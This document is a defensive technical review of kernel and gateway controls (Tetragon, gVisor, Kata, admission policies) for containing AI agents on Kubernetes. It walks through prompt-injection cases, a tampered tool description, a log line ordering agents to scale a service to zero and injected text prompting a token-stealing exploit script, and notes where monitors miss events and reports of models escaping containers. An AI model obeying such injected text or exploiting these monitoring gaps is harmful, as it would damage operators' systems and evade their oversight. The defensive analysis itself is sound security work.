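Narasimha's table of permitted autonomy lets agents change development systems without approval, but the rules in the same design permit restarts and scaling only in namespaces that begin with `prod-` and refuse them elsewhere by default. The mistake is on the safe side, though it would frustrate a team that started its trial in development.

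In one of the framework's four attack walkthroughs, an outside MCP server approved months earlier changes its description to tell agents to read a secret and include it in their next call. The gateway has stored a fingerprint of the approved description, so it detects the change and quarantines the server. If that check fails, the agent still can't read the secret, and the server's pod can't connect to arbitrary outside hosts.

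The fingerprint covers the server's description but not its program, so a server with an unchanged description would pass the check even if it returned malicious text in its results. The gateway can remove some of the markup that attackers use to hide instructions, but Narasimha expects this to reduce successful injections rather than prevent them all.

A gateway also doesn't control what a program does inside the agent's own container. Tigera's *Multi-Layer Policy for Securing AI Agents* gives the example of a compromised agent that holds a valid token and reads credential files locally. A file read never passes through the gateway, but a kernel rule can block it. Tigera sells a product that covers both the gateway and the container, though the argument doesn't depend on it.

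#### A second check at the API server

Narasimha repeats the most important limits in the admission policy that protects the `kube-` namespaces. The policy also stops agents from deleting Deployments and StatefulSets or scaling them to zero, even if a request reaches the API server without going through the gateway.

In the framework's walkthrough of a log injection, the defence depends on overlapping controls. An attacker writes a log line instructing any agent that reads it to free capacity by scaling the service `checkout` to zero. A separate agent with only read-only tools summarises the log for the agent that plans the response. If the planning agent still tries to scale `checkout` down, the gateway blocks the request. If the gateway is misconfigured, the API server is supposed to reject it.

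With the policy as published, the API server would probably accept the change. The policy applies only to accounts in the `agents` namespace, but agents in this architecture have no access to the API server. A tool server makes the change for them, using its own account in another namespace. The API server therefore checks the tool server's account, which the policy doesn't cover. The remedy is to add tool accounts to the policy's condition, and Narasimha says elsewhere that the policies should match those accounts as well.

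An operator can test this without changing the service. For a tool account called `k8s-tool` in the namespace `tools`, the command is:

```bash
kubectl scale deployment checkout -n prod-payments --replicas=0 \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:tools:k8s-tool --dry-run=server
```

The API server should reject the request with the policy's own message. A generic "forbidden" error would mean that RBAC blocked the request first, so the policy was not tested.

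Some harm comes from repeating a permitted action too often, as when the agent in Narasimha's walkthrough keeps restarting a service. Narasimha's framework limits how many changes an agent may make to one object, and a circuit breaker hands the incident to a person after repeated failures. The framework does not automatically stop a single permitted change that is a bad idea. A reviewer has to notice it, and may miss it if the agent asks for approval too often.

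### A rule covers only the operations it hooks

A kernel rule has no effect on an operation that none of its hooks covers. In designing ClawLess, Lu and colleagues had to map each permission in their model to the system calls that use it, and even simple permissions needed several:

| Permission | Some of the system calls involved |
|---|---|
| Read a file | `read`, `mmap`, `sendfile` |
| Write to a file | `write`, `mmap`, `sendfile` |
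| Change a directory | `mkdir`, `rmdir`, `creat` |
| Send through a socket | `sendto`, `sendmsg` |

`sendfile` appears twice because it copies data directly from one file to another file or a socket, so it needs permission to read the source and write to the destination.

Hooks on the kernel's security checks catch some operations that rules on individual system calls miss. For example, `sendfile` triggers `security_file_permission` once for each side of the copy. These hooks also cover io_uring, a Linux feature that lets a program queue many file and network operations without a separate system call for each. A rule on the `read` system call alone would not run for a queued read.

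Choosing coverage works best if the operator starts with the thing to protect and lists what could happen to it. For the directory `/srv/records/` from the earlier example, the list might look like this, with each test run on a disposable file in the directory:

| What could happen to a file | Hook | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A program adds data | `security_file_permission` | `echo test >> file` |
| A program changes it through a memory mapping | `security_mmap_file` | A short Python script that uses `mmap` |
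| A program shortens it | `security_path_truncate`, and `security_file_truncate` from Linux 6.2 | `truncate -s 0 file` |
| A program deletes it | `security_inode_unlink` | `rm file` |
| A program moves it | `security_inode_rename` | `mv file /tmp/` |

The tests need repeating after a kernel upgrade, as the row on shortening shows. Linux 6.2 moved part of that check to a new function, so a rule that passed on an older kernel can miss the same command on a newer one.

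Falco, an open-source tool that compares kernel events with rules and raises alerts, provides a program for such tests. The operator lists actions and the rule that each should trigger, and the program performs the actions and reports whether the rules fired. According to the release notes for Falco 0.44, two of Falco's own rules, for known vulnerabilities in the Linux programs sudo and Polkit, hadn't been working because they checked a user ID that changes when a program gains privileges. The release switched them to one that doesn't change. A team that had installed these rules without testing them would have taken the lack of alerts to mean that nobody had tried to exploit the vulnerabilities.

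### Containers share the kernel that enforces the rules

Tetragon's rules are only as secure as the kernel they share with the agent's container. LinuxInsider reports that language models have escaped from containers in controlled tests.

gVisor and Kata both put another kernel in between. gVisor's kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program. It handles most of the container's system calls itself and makes a restricted set of calls to the host, so an attacker normally has to break the Sentry before attacking the host kernel. Kata starts each pod in a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine.

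Lu and colleagues prefer gVisor, partly because they think deploying virtual machines in the cloud is infeasible without high privileges. That objection seems out of date, since Narasimha lists Kata as a managed option on AKS. GKE offers gVisor as a managed option, while on EKS the operator has to install and update gVisor or Kata.

Both have drawbacks. According to Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, which describes the managed version of gVisor, programs that make many small system calls may need more powerful machines. A coding agent's builds and tests often make many such calls, so they are worth measuring first. gVisor also can't run privileged containers. Some code, including storage drivers, stays outside its protection, and a flaw in that code could still compromise the whole node.

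Somebody may also forget to turn the protection on, and a pod whose definition omits the runtime setting normally starts in a standard container without warning. Agent Sandbox, the Kubernetes project behind Narasimha's sandboxes, has a *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* that makes the API server reject a `Sandbox` object that mounts an access token, requests extra privileges or doesn't specify gVisor. The policy also checks the helper containers that run before the main one. The project tests it with one valid sandbox and 17 faulty ones. The policy examines only `Sandbox` objects, so the operator needs another rule to stop people from starting ordinary pods in the same namespace.

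### Whether host rules work with gVisor or Kata

A second kernel, such as gVisor's Sentry, protects the host but hides much of the information that Tetragon's rules need. The host kernel's hooks don't run for system calls that the Sentry handles. InfoQ (2022) reports that, for this reason, neither Falco's kernel module nor its eBPF programs could originally monitor gVisor containers.

When an agent in gVisor starts Bash and then `curl`, Tetragon's log on the host contains no `process_exec` event for either, only events for gVisor's own processes. A Tetragon hook on the host's `tcp_connect` normally misses the agent's connections too, because gVisor uses its own network stack and doesn't call that function. The packets still leave through the pod's network interface, where Cilium's policies can block them.

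#### File opens in gVisor

Files are less clear-cut, because many of them are stored on the host and gVisor has to reach them somehow. gVisor's *Filesystem* describes several arrangements, with different consequences for a Tetragon rule:

| Arrangement | What happens on the host | Effect on a file rule |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access (the default) | The sandbox process opens the file itself | The hook can run, but for a gVisor process and perhaps with another path |
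| Direct access turned off | A helper process, the gofer, opens the file | The same, with the gofer as the process |
| Changes to the container's main file tree (default setting) | gVisor stores them all in one hidden file | The rule can't tell the changed files apart |
| Changes kept in memory | gVisor opens no file | The hook doesn't run |
| A read-only image in the EROFS format | The Sentry reads the image from memory | The hook doesn't run |

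The path that Tetragon works out on the host may differ from the one the program used because of how gVisor sets up direct access. The gofer assembles the container's files in its own file tree and passes the sandbox process an open handle for each mount. The sandbox process, whose own root directory is empty, opens files relative to those handles.

Turning direct access off doesn't solve this problem, and it slows file operations. gVisor (2023) reports that turning direct access on cut the running time of realistic workloads by 12%. The reason to turn it off is security, because the sandbox process then needs fewer privileges and can make fewer kinds of system call.

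In Kata, the virtual machine's kernel handles every file open. The host usually runs a separate process that shares volumes with the virtual machine. A hook on the host can run when that process opens a file, but it gets the host's path for the file, not the container's. Opening a file on the virtual machine's own disk doesn't cause a separate open on the host.

#### The framework's malicious-code walkthrough

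In Narasimha's remaining walkthrough, injected text causes the agent to write a script that looks for an access token and then tries to exploit a kernel vulnerability. The framework lists four defences in the sandbox: there is no token to find, a Tetragon rule kills the script when it opens the token's path, gVisor or Kata puts a second kernel between the script and the host kernel, and the script can't connect to the outside.

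The Tetragon step fails because the sandbox has no token to open and gVisor stands between the script and the hook. In Kata, the rule would detect at most the process that shares the volume. The other three defences don't depend on Tetragon, and together they stop this attack unless the script can also exploit a flaw in gVisor or Kata.

The operator loses the warning, so whoever planted the text can try something else unnoticed. As future work, Narasimha proposes testing whether each control stops the attack alone, with the other defences switched off. Here, that means mounting a worthless token in a gVisor sandbox, opening the token and checking whether Tetragon reacts.

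GKE has a comparable problem. According to ARMO, a security vendor, Google documents GKE Sandbox as incompatible with its Container Threat Detection, though Narasimha's table of cloud services pairs the two. ARMO also says the security dashboard can still show the detector as enabled when it is inactive on the agents' nodes.

#### Monitoring from inside the sandbox

gVisor can report what its containers do. gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* says that it offers trace points for all system calls and sends the resulting events to a process outside the sandbox. Voznika (2022), in *Threat Detection in gVisor*, gives the example of a web server that an attacker has taken over. The attacker writes a script to `/tmp` and makes it executable. The monitoring process knows that the server never does this, raises an alert and can kill the container. This is a blunter response than `Override`.

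Few ready-made tools use gVisor's monitoring events. Falco added support in 2022 and removed it in version 0.44. Its developers announced the removal in the 0.43 release notes, citing evidence of little use and events that weren't fully equivalent to those from the kernel. An operator now has to write a monitoring process or find a commercial one. In Kata, the operator can run an eBPF tool inside the virtual machine if the guest kernel supports it. An attacker who took over that kernel could turn the tool off but would still have to escape the virtual machine.

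Rules on the host remain useful for watching gVisor and Kata themselves. If a sandbox process starts a shell on the host, an attacker may have escaped. These processes run fixed code, so an operator can learn their normal behaviour far more reliably than an agent's.

### Combining a second kernel with rules on system calls

ClawLess is an attempt to have both kinds of protection. It runs the agent in gVisor and uses eBPF programs to check system calls against a policy. Lu and colleagues express the policy through five permissions: Read, Write, Append, Visible and NoExecute. Visible lets an agent refer to a credential without reading it. The permissions apply in three scopes, which are the agent, a stricter sandbox for scripts that the agent downloads or writes, and the monitor that supervises both. For every file, process or socket *e*, the permissions *P* must satisfy:

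```
P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor)
```

A script can therefore never have a permission that the agent lacks. Execution is instead expressed as a prohibition, because a more trusted scope should run fewer unknown programs.

Before ClawLess loads a configuration, a solver (a program that finds contradictions between logical conditions) checks it against the policies. This is useful because policies can conflict, as two of the published examples do if taken literally. One requires the agent to have NoExecute for everything on the system, while the other gives it exactly one permission for credentials, Visible. No configuration that contains a credential can satisfy both. Adding NoExecute to the second policy resolves the conflict.

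A compiler then turns the policy into a handler for each system call. An eBPF program runs at the kernel's common entry point for system calls, reads the call's number and jumps to the matching handler. For `read`, the handler looks up the file's path and checks it. The operator can replace a handler while the agent is running. A policy can depend on the agent's earlier actions, for example by closing outgoing connections once the agent has read a sensitive file.

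The weak point of ClawLess is how it combines gVisor with eBPF. Lu and colleagues don't explain how the eBPF program gets the agent's original system calls. If the program runs in the host kernel, gVisor has already handled most of those calls before they could reach it. gVisor's own trace points could supply them, but then a process outside the kernel would make the decision. The choice of hook is also a problem, because an eBPF program at that entry point can send a signal but can't return an error, and the forbidden call may still take effect. Lu and colleagues report no tests of ClawLess's protection or speed, so their paper is better evidence that the combination is desirable than that it works.

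### Which control stops which threat

In the table below, the kernel rules run on the host, and those about an agent's files and programs assume a standard container.

| Threat | Control that stops it | Part left to kernel rules |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text leads to a harmful tool call | Gateway checks on arguments, repeated at the API server | None for the call; limits on commands the agent runs in its container |
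| The agent makes a permitted but harmful change | Human review | None |
| A user acts through an agent with wider permissions | A token that names both the user and the agent | None |
| Secrets leave through the model's address | Credentials that stay with the tools; redacted logs | Block the agent's programs from reading secret files |
| A program uploads data to an unknown server | Network policy based on host names | Record which program tried to connect |
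| A tool server turns malicious | Fingerprints of tool descriptions; no open internet access for the server | Limit files and programs in the server's container |
| Injected text enters the agent's long-term memory | A record of each entry's source; review before saving | None |
| The agent repeats a harmful repair | Limits on changes; a circuit breaker | None |
| Generated code steals an access token | No token in the pod | Block access if someone mounts a token by mistake |
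| The agent deletes or overwrites local files | Read-only mounts where possible | Protect particular paths inside writable directories |
| Generated code exploits the host kernel | gVisor or Kata | Watch their processes on the host for signs of an escape |

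## How mature the approach is

Tetragon is a mature tool for recording what programs do. Less public evidence exists for its enforcement, and its use on AI agents is newer still. Evidence for that use comes mostly from companies describing their own products and researchers testing their own prototypes.

### Tetragon's history and releases

Isovalent started Tetragon in 2020 as part of a commercial product, Cilium Enterprise, according to SDxCentral (2023). The company released major parts of it as open source in May 2022 (Isovalent, 2022), and version 1.0 followed in November 2023. Tetragon now belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which also hosts Kubernetes.

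A paid edition that extends the open-source project became available in the same month as version 1.0, according to Isovalent (2023). The two editions have separate version numbers. Isovalent (2025) announced version 1.15 of the paid edition at the start of 2025, more than a year before the open-source project reached 1.7. Operators reading about a feature should therefore check which edition has it.

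Tetragon is under active development. More than 150 people had contributed over 2,000 changes by version 1.0, according to Graf in *Tetragon 1.0*. Version 1.7.0, which GitPedia's *Tetragon* dates to 29 April 2026, contains 738 changes, and a patch release, 1.7.1, followed.

Even the patch release, Tetragon 1.7.1, depends on a library version with a known vulnerability. Chainguard's *CGA-xvff-8hmx-43ch*, a security notice from a company that sells hardened container images, describes the flaw, which is in the library Tetragon uses to load eBPF programs. A newer version of the library fixes it but lacks a function that Tetragon 1.7.1 calls, so a team on 1.7.1 has to wait for a new Tetragon release or change the source code.

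#### Who uses it, and for what

SDxCentral names Palantir, GitHub and Bell as early users of Tetragon, and Nationwide, Ripple and Roche as later ones. The notes for version 1.7 also list Reddit. These large organisations have demanding systems, so their use of Tetragon is good evidence that it runs reliably at scale.

These companies' use of Tetragon is weaker evidence that its enforcement is mature. Graf calls version 1.0 "production ready" for gathering security data, and the GitHub engineer whom Graf quotes praises it for helping to answer questions about network activity. The ready-made policies in Tetragon's library also only observe. Some of these companies may well use Tetragon to block actions, but they haven't said publicly how often a rule stops the wrong program.

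The security firm Cure53 tested Tetragon and examined its code line by line before version 1.0. According to Graf, it found only five problems, all of low severity. That is a good result, but Graf's company wrote the summary, and developers have changed much of the code since.

#### The alpha label and recent fixes

Every tracing policy begins with `apiVersion: cilium.io/v1alpha1`. In Kubernetes, "alpha" marks a format that may change incompatibly in a later release. Large companies have run Tetragon for years, but its policy format is still changing, as the deprecation of `FollowFD` shows.

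Version 1.7 also fixed bugs that could make a rule behave differently from its text. One was in `matchBinaries` with the operator `NotIn`, which matches every program except those on a list, and could go wrong when Tetragon had no record of the process. Another affected `NotEqual` when a rule listed several numbers. Such bugs are common in software, but these were in the code that decides whether an agent's action goes ahead.

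Other changes in the same release make policy mistakes easier to notice. Tetragon now checks tracepoints and LSM hooks before it creates anything in the kernel, and rejects policies that name invalid ones. It also rejects some return-value actions that earlier versions accepted but ignored.

### How much Tetragon slows a machine

When Tetragon 1.0 was released, John Fastabend of Isovalent said that its overhead can be below 2% in many situations. The figure comes from Graf's benchmarks. The main one compiled the Linux kernel, which starts many short-lived programs and produced about 2,600 events per second. Recording process events added 1.68% overhead, or 2.46% when Tetragon also wrote every event to disk.

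Another test in the same article showed more overhead than the one Graf calls a worst case. A program opened new network connections as fast as it could while Tetragon watched for suspicious ones, and the connection rate fell by 5.88%. Logging every connection added even more overhead. The 2% claim therefore fits process tracking better than network monitoring.

*Evaluating the performance of eBPF-based security software in a virtualized 5G cluster* (Panaite, 2024) tested a much heavier process load, with a program creating about 20,000 processes per second on an eight-core machine. It reports that Tetragon added 5.04 percentage points to the machine's processor use and Tracee added 4.78, yet it describes Tetragon as slightly lighter. The individual readings average 4.4 points for Tetragon and 4.7 for Tracee, which fits that description better. Either way, the gap is too small to rank the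 tools.

The overhead is much larger as a share of the workload. Five percentage points of eight cores is 0.4 of a core, and the test program used roughly one core, so Tetragon added well over a third to the program's own CPU use. But the program did nothing except create processes. At 20,000 processes per second, the overhead is about 20 microseconds each. A command that starts ten processes would need about 0.2 milliseconds more CPU time, which an agent's user would not notice.

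Galletta cites a separate study that found a 9.79% overhead for Tetragon, higher than any figure Isovalent has published. These figures could all be right, because overhead depends mainly on how often a hook runs and what happens each time. *BEACON* (2025), a prototype that hooks every system call to generate policies for containers, reduced throughput by 5.6% on average through monitoring alone.

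#### Why the tool's own processor use is misleading

Syairozi and Arizal, in *Comparative Analysis of eBPF-Based Runtime Security Monitoring Tools*, measured the resources that three tools used on small Kubernetes clusters:

| Tool | Processor use when idle | Memory when idle |
|---|---|---|
| Tetragon | 0.0065 cores | 635 MB |
| Tracee | 0.0916 cores | 573 MB |
| Falco | 0.4315 cores | 397 MB |

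The processor-time figures, which are almost zero for Tetragon, cover only each tool's own pods. Linux normally counts an eBPF program's running time towards the process that triggered the hook. If an agent opens a file and Tetragon's program checks the path, the check counts as the agent's processor time. The comparison therefore favours tools that do more of their filtering in the kernel. An operator has to time the agent's work with and without Tetragon to find the full overhead.

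#### Filtering in the kernel

The cost also depends on where a tool discards the events it doesn't need. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, ran the same workload in two Docker containers and monitored only one of them. They wrote their own small eBPF programs, so the results concern the technique and not Tetragon itself. With programs on LSM hooks, processor time rose by:

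| Where the other container's events are discarded | Accepting connections | Creating files | Creating processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the eBPF program runs | 0.69% | 7.89% | 0.45% |
| Inside the eBPF program | 0.85% | 8.55% | 0.85% |
| In user space | 1.65% | 9.55% | 1.66% |

Discarding other containers' events before an LSM program runs requires Linux 6.0 or later, which can attach the program to a single cgroup. Houssel and colleagues list Tetragon among the tools that instead filter by container inside the program, so a policy for one agent's pod still adds a small overhead to every other pod on the node.

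File operations add far more overhead than connections or new processes in every row, but the choice of hook can reduce it. Programs attached to the system call had to examine 100,000 file openings to find the 50,000 that created a file, while the LSM hook ran only for those 50,000.

Recording whether an operation succeeded also adds overhead, because a kprobe must run when the function returns as well as when it starts. For file creation, this raised the overhead of a kprobe on the LSM wrapper from 8.99% to 12.99%. Operators can reduce overhead by requesting return values only in rules that need them.

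#### More policies and lost events

Each extra policy can add another check to the same operation. There appears to be no published measurement of how Tetragon slows down as policies accumulate, although opening files under ActPlane became markedly slower with more rules. Operators can measure the slowdown using Tetragon's metric for the time its eBPF programs take. In versions before 1.7, the metric's name gave the unit as seconds, but the values were in nanoseconds.

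At very high event rates, a monitoring tool may also lose events, because the kernel puts them in a buffer of limited size that can fill faster than the tool reads it. Houssel and colleagues tested four systems that turn events into a graph of what influenced what, and all four lost 90 to 100% of their events in most workloads. A fifth, eAudit, wrote compact raw records and lost none, although it monitored 81 system calls. This suggests that much of the loss comes from the processing after capture rather than from eBPF itself.

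They conclude that most tools in the general-purpose monitoring category, which includes Tetragon, remain "slow and lossy". This criticism applies mainly to recording broad sets of events. A Tetragon policy that reports only when a process opens an access token would rarely fill a buffer.

Blocking still works when events are lost, but investigators may find no record of the attempt. On a busy node, a broad monitoring policy could generate so many events that the few most important ones are lost.

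None of these benchmarks measured enforcement. Refusing an operation probably adds little more overhead than matching it, since both require the same check. Any delay users notice is more likely to come from an agent retrying a blocked command.

### Falco, KubeArmor and Tracee

Operators who look for a tool of this kind usually also find Falco, KubeArmor and Tracee. The main difference for restraining an agent is whether the tool acts before or after the operation:

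| Tool | Main purpose | How it responds to a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Falco | Detection | Raises an alert, which another program or a person can act on |
| Tracee | Detection and forensic records | Records the event and raises an alert |
| KubeArmor | Prevention | Refuses the action through a Linux security module |
| Tetragon | Both | Records the event, returns an error or ends the process |

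*Comparative Analysis of Open-Source Kubernetes Runtime Security Tools* (Raju, 2025) groups Tetragon with Falco and Tracee as tools that trace activity, and describes only KubeArmor as enforcing policies. That matches how many teams use Tetragon, but it leaves out Tetragon's enforcement actions, `Override` and `Sigkill`.

Detection can come too late to prevent damage by an agent. Syairozi and Arizal simulated a container escape, an overload attack and secret cryptocurrency mining, 20 times each. Falco, Tetragon and Tracee detected all of them, with average detection times between 0.42 and 1.62 seconds from the start of the attack. An agent's `rm` command can delete a directory in less time.

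The same study reports no false alarms, but its attacks used well-known programs such as the mining tool `xmrig`, which ordinary workloads don't need to run. A coding agent that compiles and runs new programs all day would be a much harder test.

KubeArmor may be enough for simple rules about files and programs, and its policies require less knowledge of kernel functions, but it may also use more resources. Raju summarises a 2023 laboratory comparison by Malik and van Vugt in which KubeArmor had strong enforcement but high processor and memory use. Panaite also measured KubeArmor, but outside Kubernetes, where it could not filter the events, so the figure isn't comparable with the others.

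Tetragon is the better choice when an operator needs to select a particular kernel function or combine detailed records with blocking. Falco suits teams that mainly want alerts. A team can run Falco beside KubeArmor or Tetragon, but this adds the overhead of both tools and leaves two sets of rules to maintain.

### The skill and upkeep a team needs

Panaite's thesis gives a rare outside account of what adopting Tetragon involves. The Japanese company Rakuten monitored a 5G network with its own eBPF platform, which required users to write programs in a language such as C. Panaite examined whether Tetragon could replace that platform and concluded that Tetragon could monitor a large cluster, after "an initial steep learning curve".

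Besides writing policies, Panaite had to use Tetragon's JSON logs, because the metrics showed that an event had occurred but not which file or program it involved. This meant running a log collector on every node, sending the logs to a central store, learning the store's query language and building dashboards. Alerts came from the dashboard software, so they arrived some time after the event. That delay is a good reason to put an agent's most important limits in blocking rules.

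User IDs caused another problem, because the same number can belong to different people on different machines. Agents make this worse because many of them may run under one user ID, and the kernel's record doesn't include the person who gave the instruction. The harness has to log who made each request, with a time and a pod name that someone can match to Tetragon's events.

Upkeep continues after the installation. Recent release notes give a fair impression:

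| Version | Change | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | One setting replaces five older ones for recording a process's ancestors | Update the configuration before the old settings disappear |
| 1.5 | Tetragon's own log writes `level=warn` instead of `level=warning` | Correct scripts that search for the old text |
| 1.6 | On ARM processors, kernels 4.19 and 5.4 offer limited functions | Move nodes to Linux 5.10 or later |
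| 1.7 | The daemon listens on a local socket instead of a network port | Update every program that connects to it |

None of these changes is difficult, but an operator who misses one may not see an error. For example, a script that searches for `level=warning` would keep running but find nothing. Kernel upgrades and new models for the agent also require more testing.

A team therefore needs someone who can read kernel documentation well enough to choose a hook, someone to administer the cluster, and time to run the tests after each change. One experienced engineer might do all of this for a few rules. A team with a single agent and no kernel expertise should first remove credentials from the container and restrict its network access, because these measures require less maintenance and prevent more of the likely damage. It can later add a handful of Tetragon rules for actions that no task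 needs.

### Products for AI agents

In 2026, two security companies announced finished products that apply kernel monitoring to agents. Both combine it with controls closer to the model, as the seven-layer framework recommends.

Tigera's Lynx routes every call an agent makes to a tool, a model or another agent through a gateway. According to Help Net Security's *Tigera introduces unified control plane for Kubernetes-based AI agent security*, the gateway refuses any call that a policy doesn't permit, and can send risky ones to a person. Lynx also uses eBPF and LSM hooks to watch system calls, files and connections, and to find unregistered agents. This kernel monitoring is meant to detect problems that get past the gateway, such as credential theft, and a separate component then quarantines the agent. On this description, Lynx mainly prevents actions at the gateway, so it isn't an example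 of Tetragon-style blocking in the kernel.

Sysdig, the company that created Falco, monitors agents both in the harness and in the kernel. Its AI Defense product can allow an action, hold it for approval or block it, and it kills the process if a forbidden action gets through, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. Policies start in alert mode, which is much like Tetragon's monitoring mode. Actions are probably held for approval in the harness, because a kernel hook can't reasonably keep a program waiting for an answer.

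Sysdig also reports that kernel monitoring records about seven processes for every action in an agent's log. The figure is plausible, since one `git` or test command can start several programs. But Sysdig doesn't say how many agents it monitored, what tasks they did or how it counted. Most of the extra processes are probably routine helpers, so the figure doesn't imply that six out of seven processes do something missing from the log.

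The company's researchers report that an AI agent in a ransomware campaign they call JADEPUFFER diagnosed and repaired a failed login in 31 seconds. A person who receives an alert will rarely respond that quickly.

Both companies say an agent can't tamper with the kernel's record. This is true only as long as the agent can't take over the kernel or the monitoring software.

Neither announcement cites a test by anyone outside the company. A buyer can't tell from them how many forbidden actions the products stop, how much legitimate work they interrupt, or how much they slow agents down. The buyer could learn more about these things from a trial on their own agents, run in alert mode with a few deliberate violations, than from the published claims.

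### How good the evidence is

The works on this subject differ greatly in what they tested and who did the testing:

| Kind of evidence | Examples | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' claims about their own products | Isovalent's benchmarks, Lynx, Sysdig AI Defense | What a product is meant to do, and its speed in conditions the company chose |
| Designs without measurements | Narasimha's framework, ClawLess | Which controls to combine |
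| Prototypes tested by their authors | ActPlane, AgentSight, BPFence, BEACON | That a technique can work in a controlled test |
| Tests by outsiders | Haesbaert, Houssel and colleagues, Panaite, Syairozi and Arizal | How a mechanism or tool behaves on particular machines |

The simplest and best-supported claim is that a correctly written rule makes the kernel refuse an operation. This follows from how Linux works, the documentation describes it in detail, and anyone with a test pod can check it within minutes. Haesbaert's SIGKILL experiments are valuable because they also concern behaviour that anyone can observe.

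Claims about speed have moderate support. Several groups have measured eBPF monitoring and found overheads from under 1% to about 13%, depending on the workload. *eBPF-PATROL* (2025), which describes another container-security prototype, reports less than 2.5%. These results give operators a reasonable idea of what to expect, but they would still need to measure the overhead on their own nodes.

The evidence that kernel rules make AI agents safer is much weaker. ActPlane has the most informative tests, but its own developers ran them, and it doesn't use Tetragon. Narasimha's framework would use Tetragon for agents, but it exists only as a design. Independent tests of Tetragon didn't include AI agents.

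Nobody appears to have published a test of Tetragon's enforcement on a working AI agent, though existing technology would be enough to run one. Researchers could give an agent several hundred ordinary tasks, hide prompt injections in some of the files it reads, and run each task twice, once with the policies only monitoring and once with them enforcing. They would then compare how many forbidden actions succeeded, how many legitimate tasks failed and how long the tasks took. A team other than Tetragon's developers should write the tasks, and the policy writers shouldn't see them beforehand.
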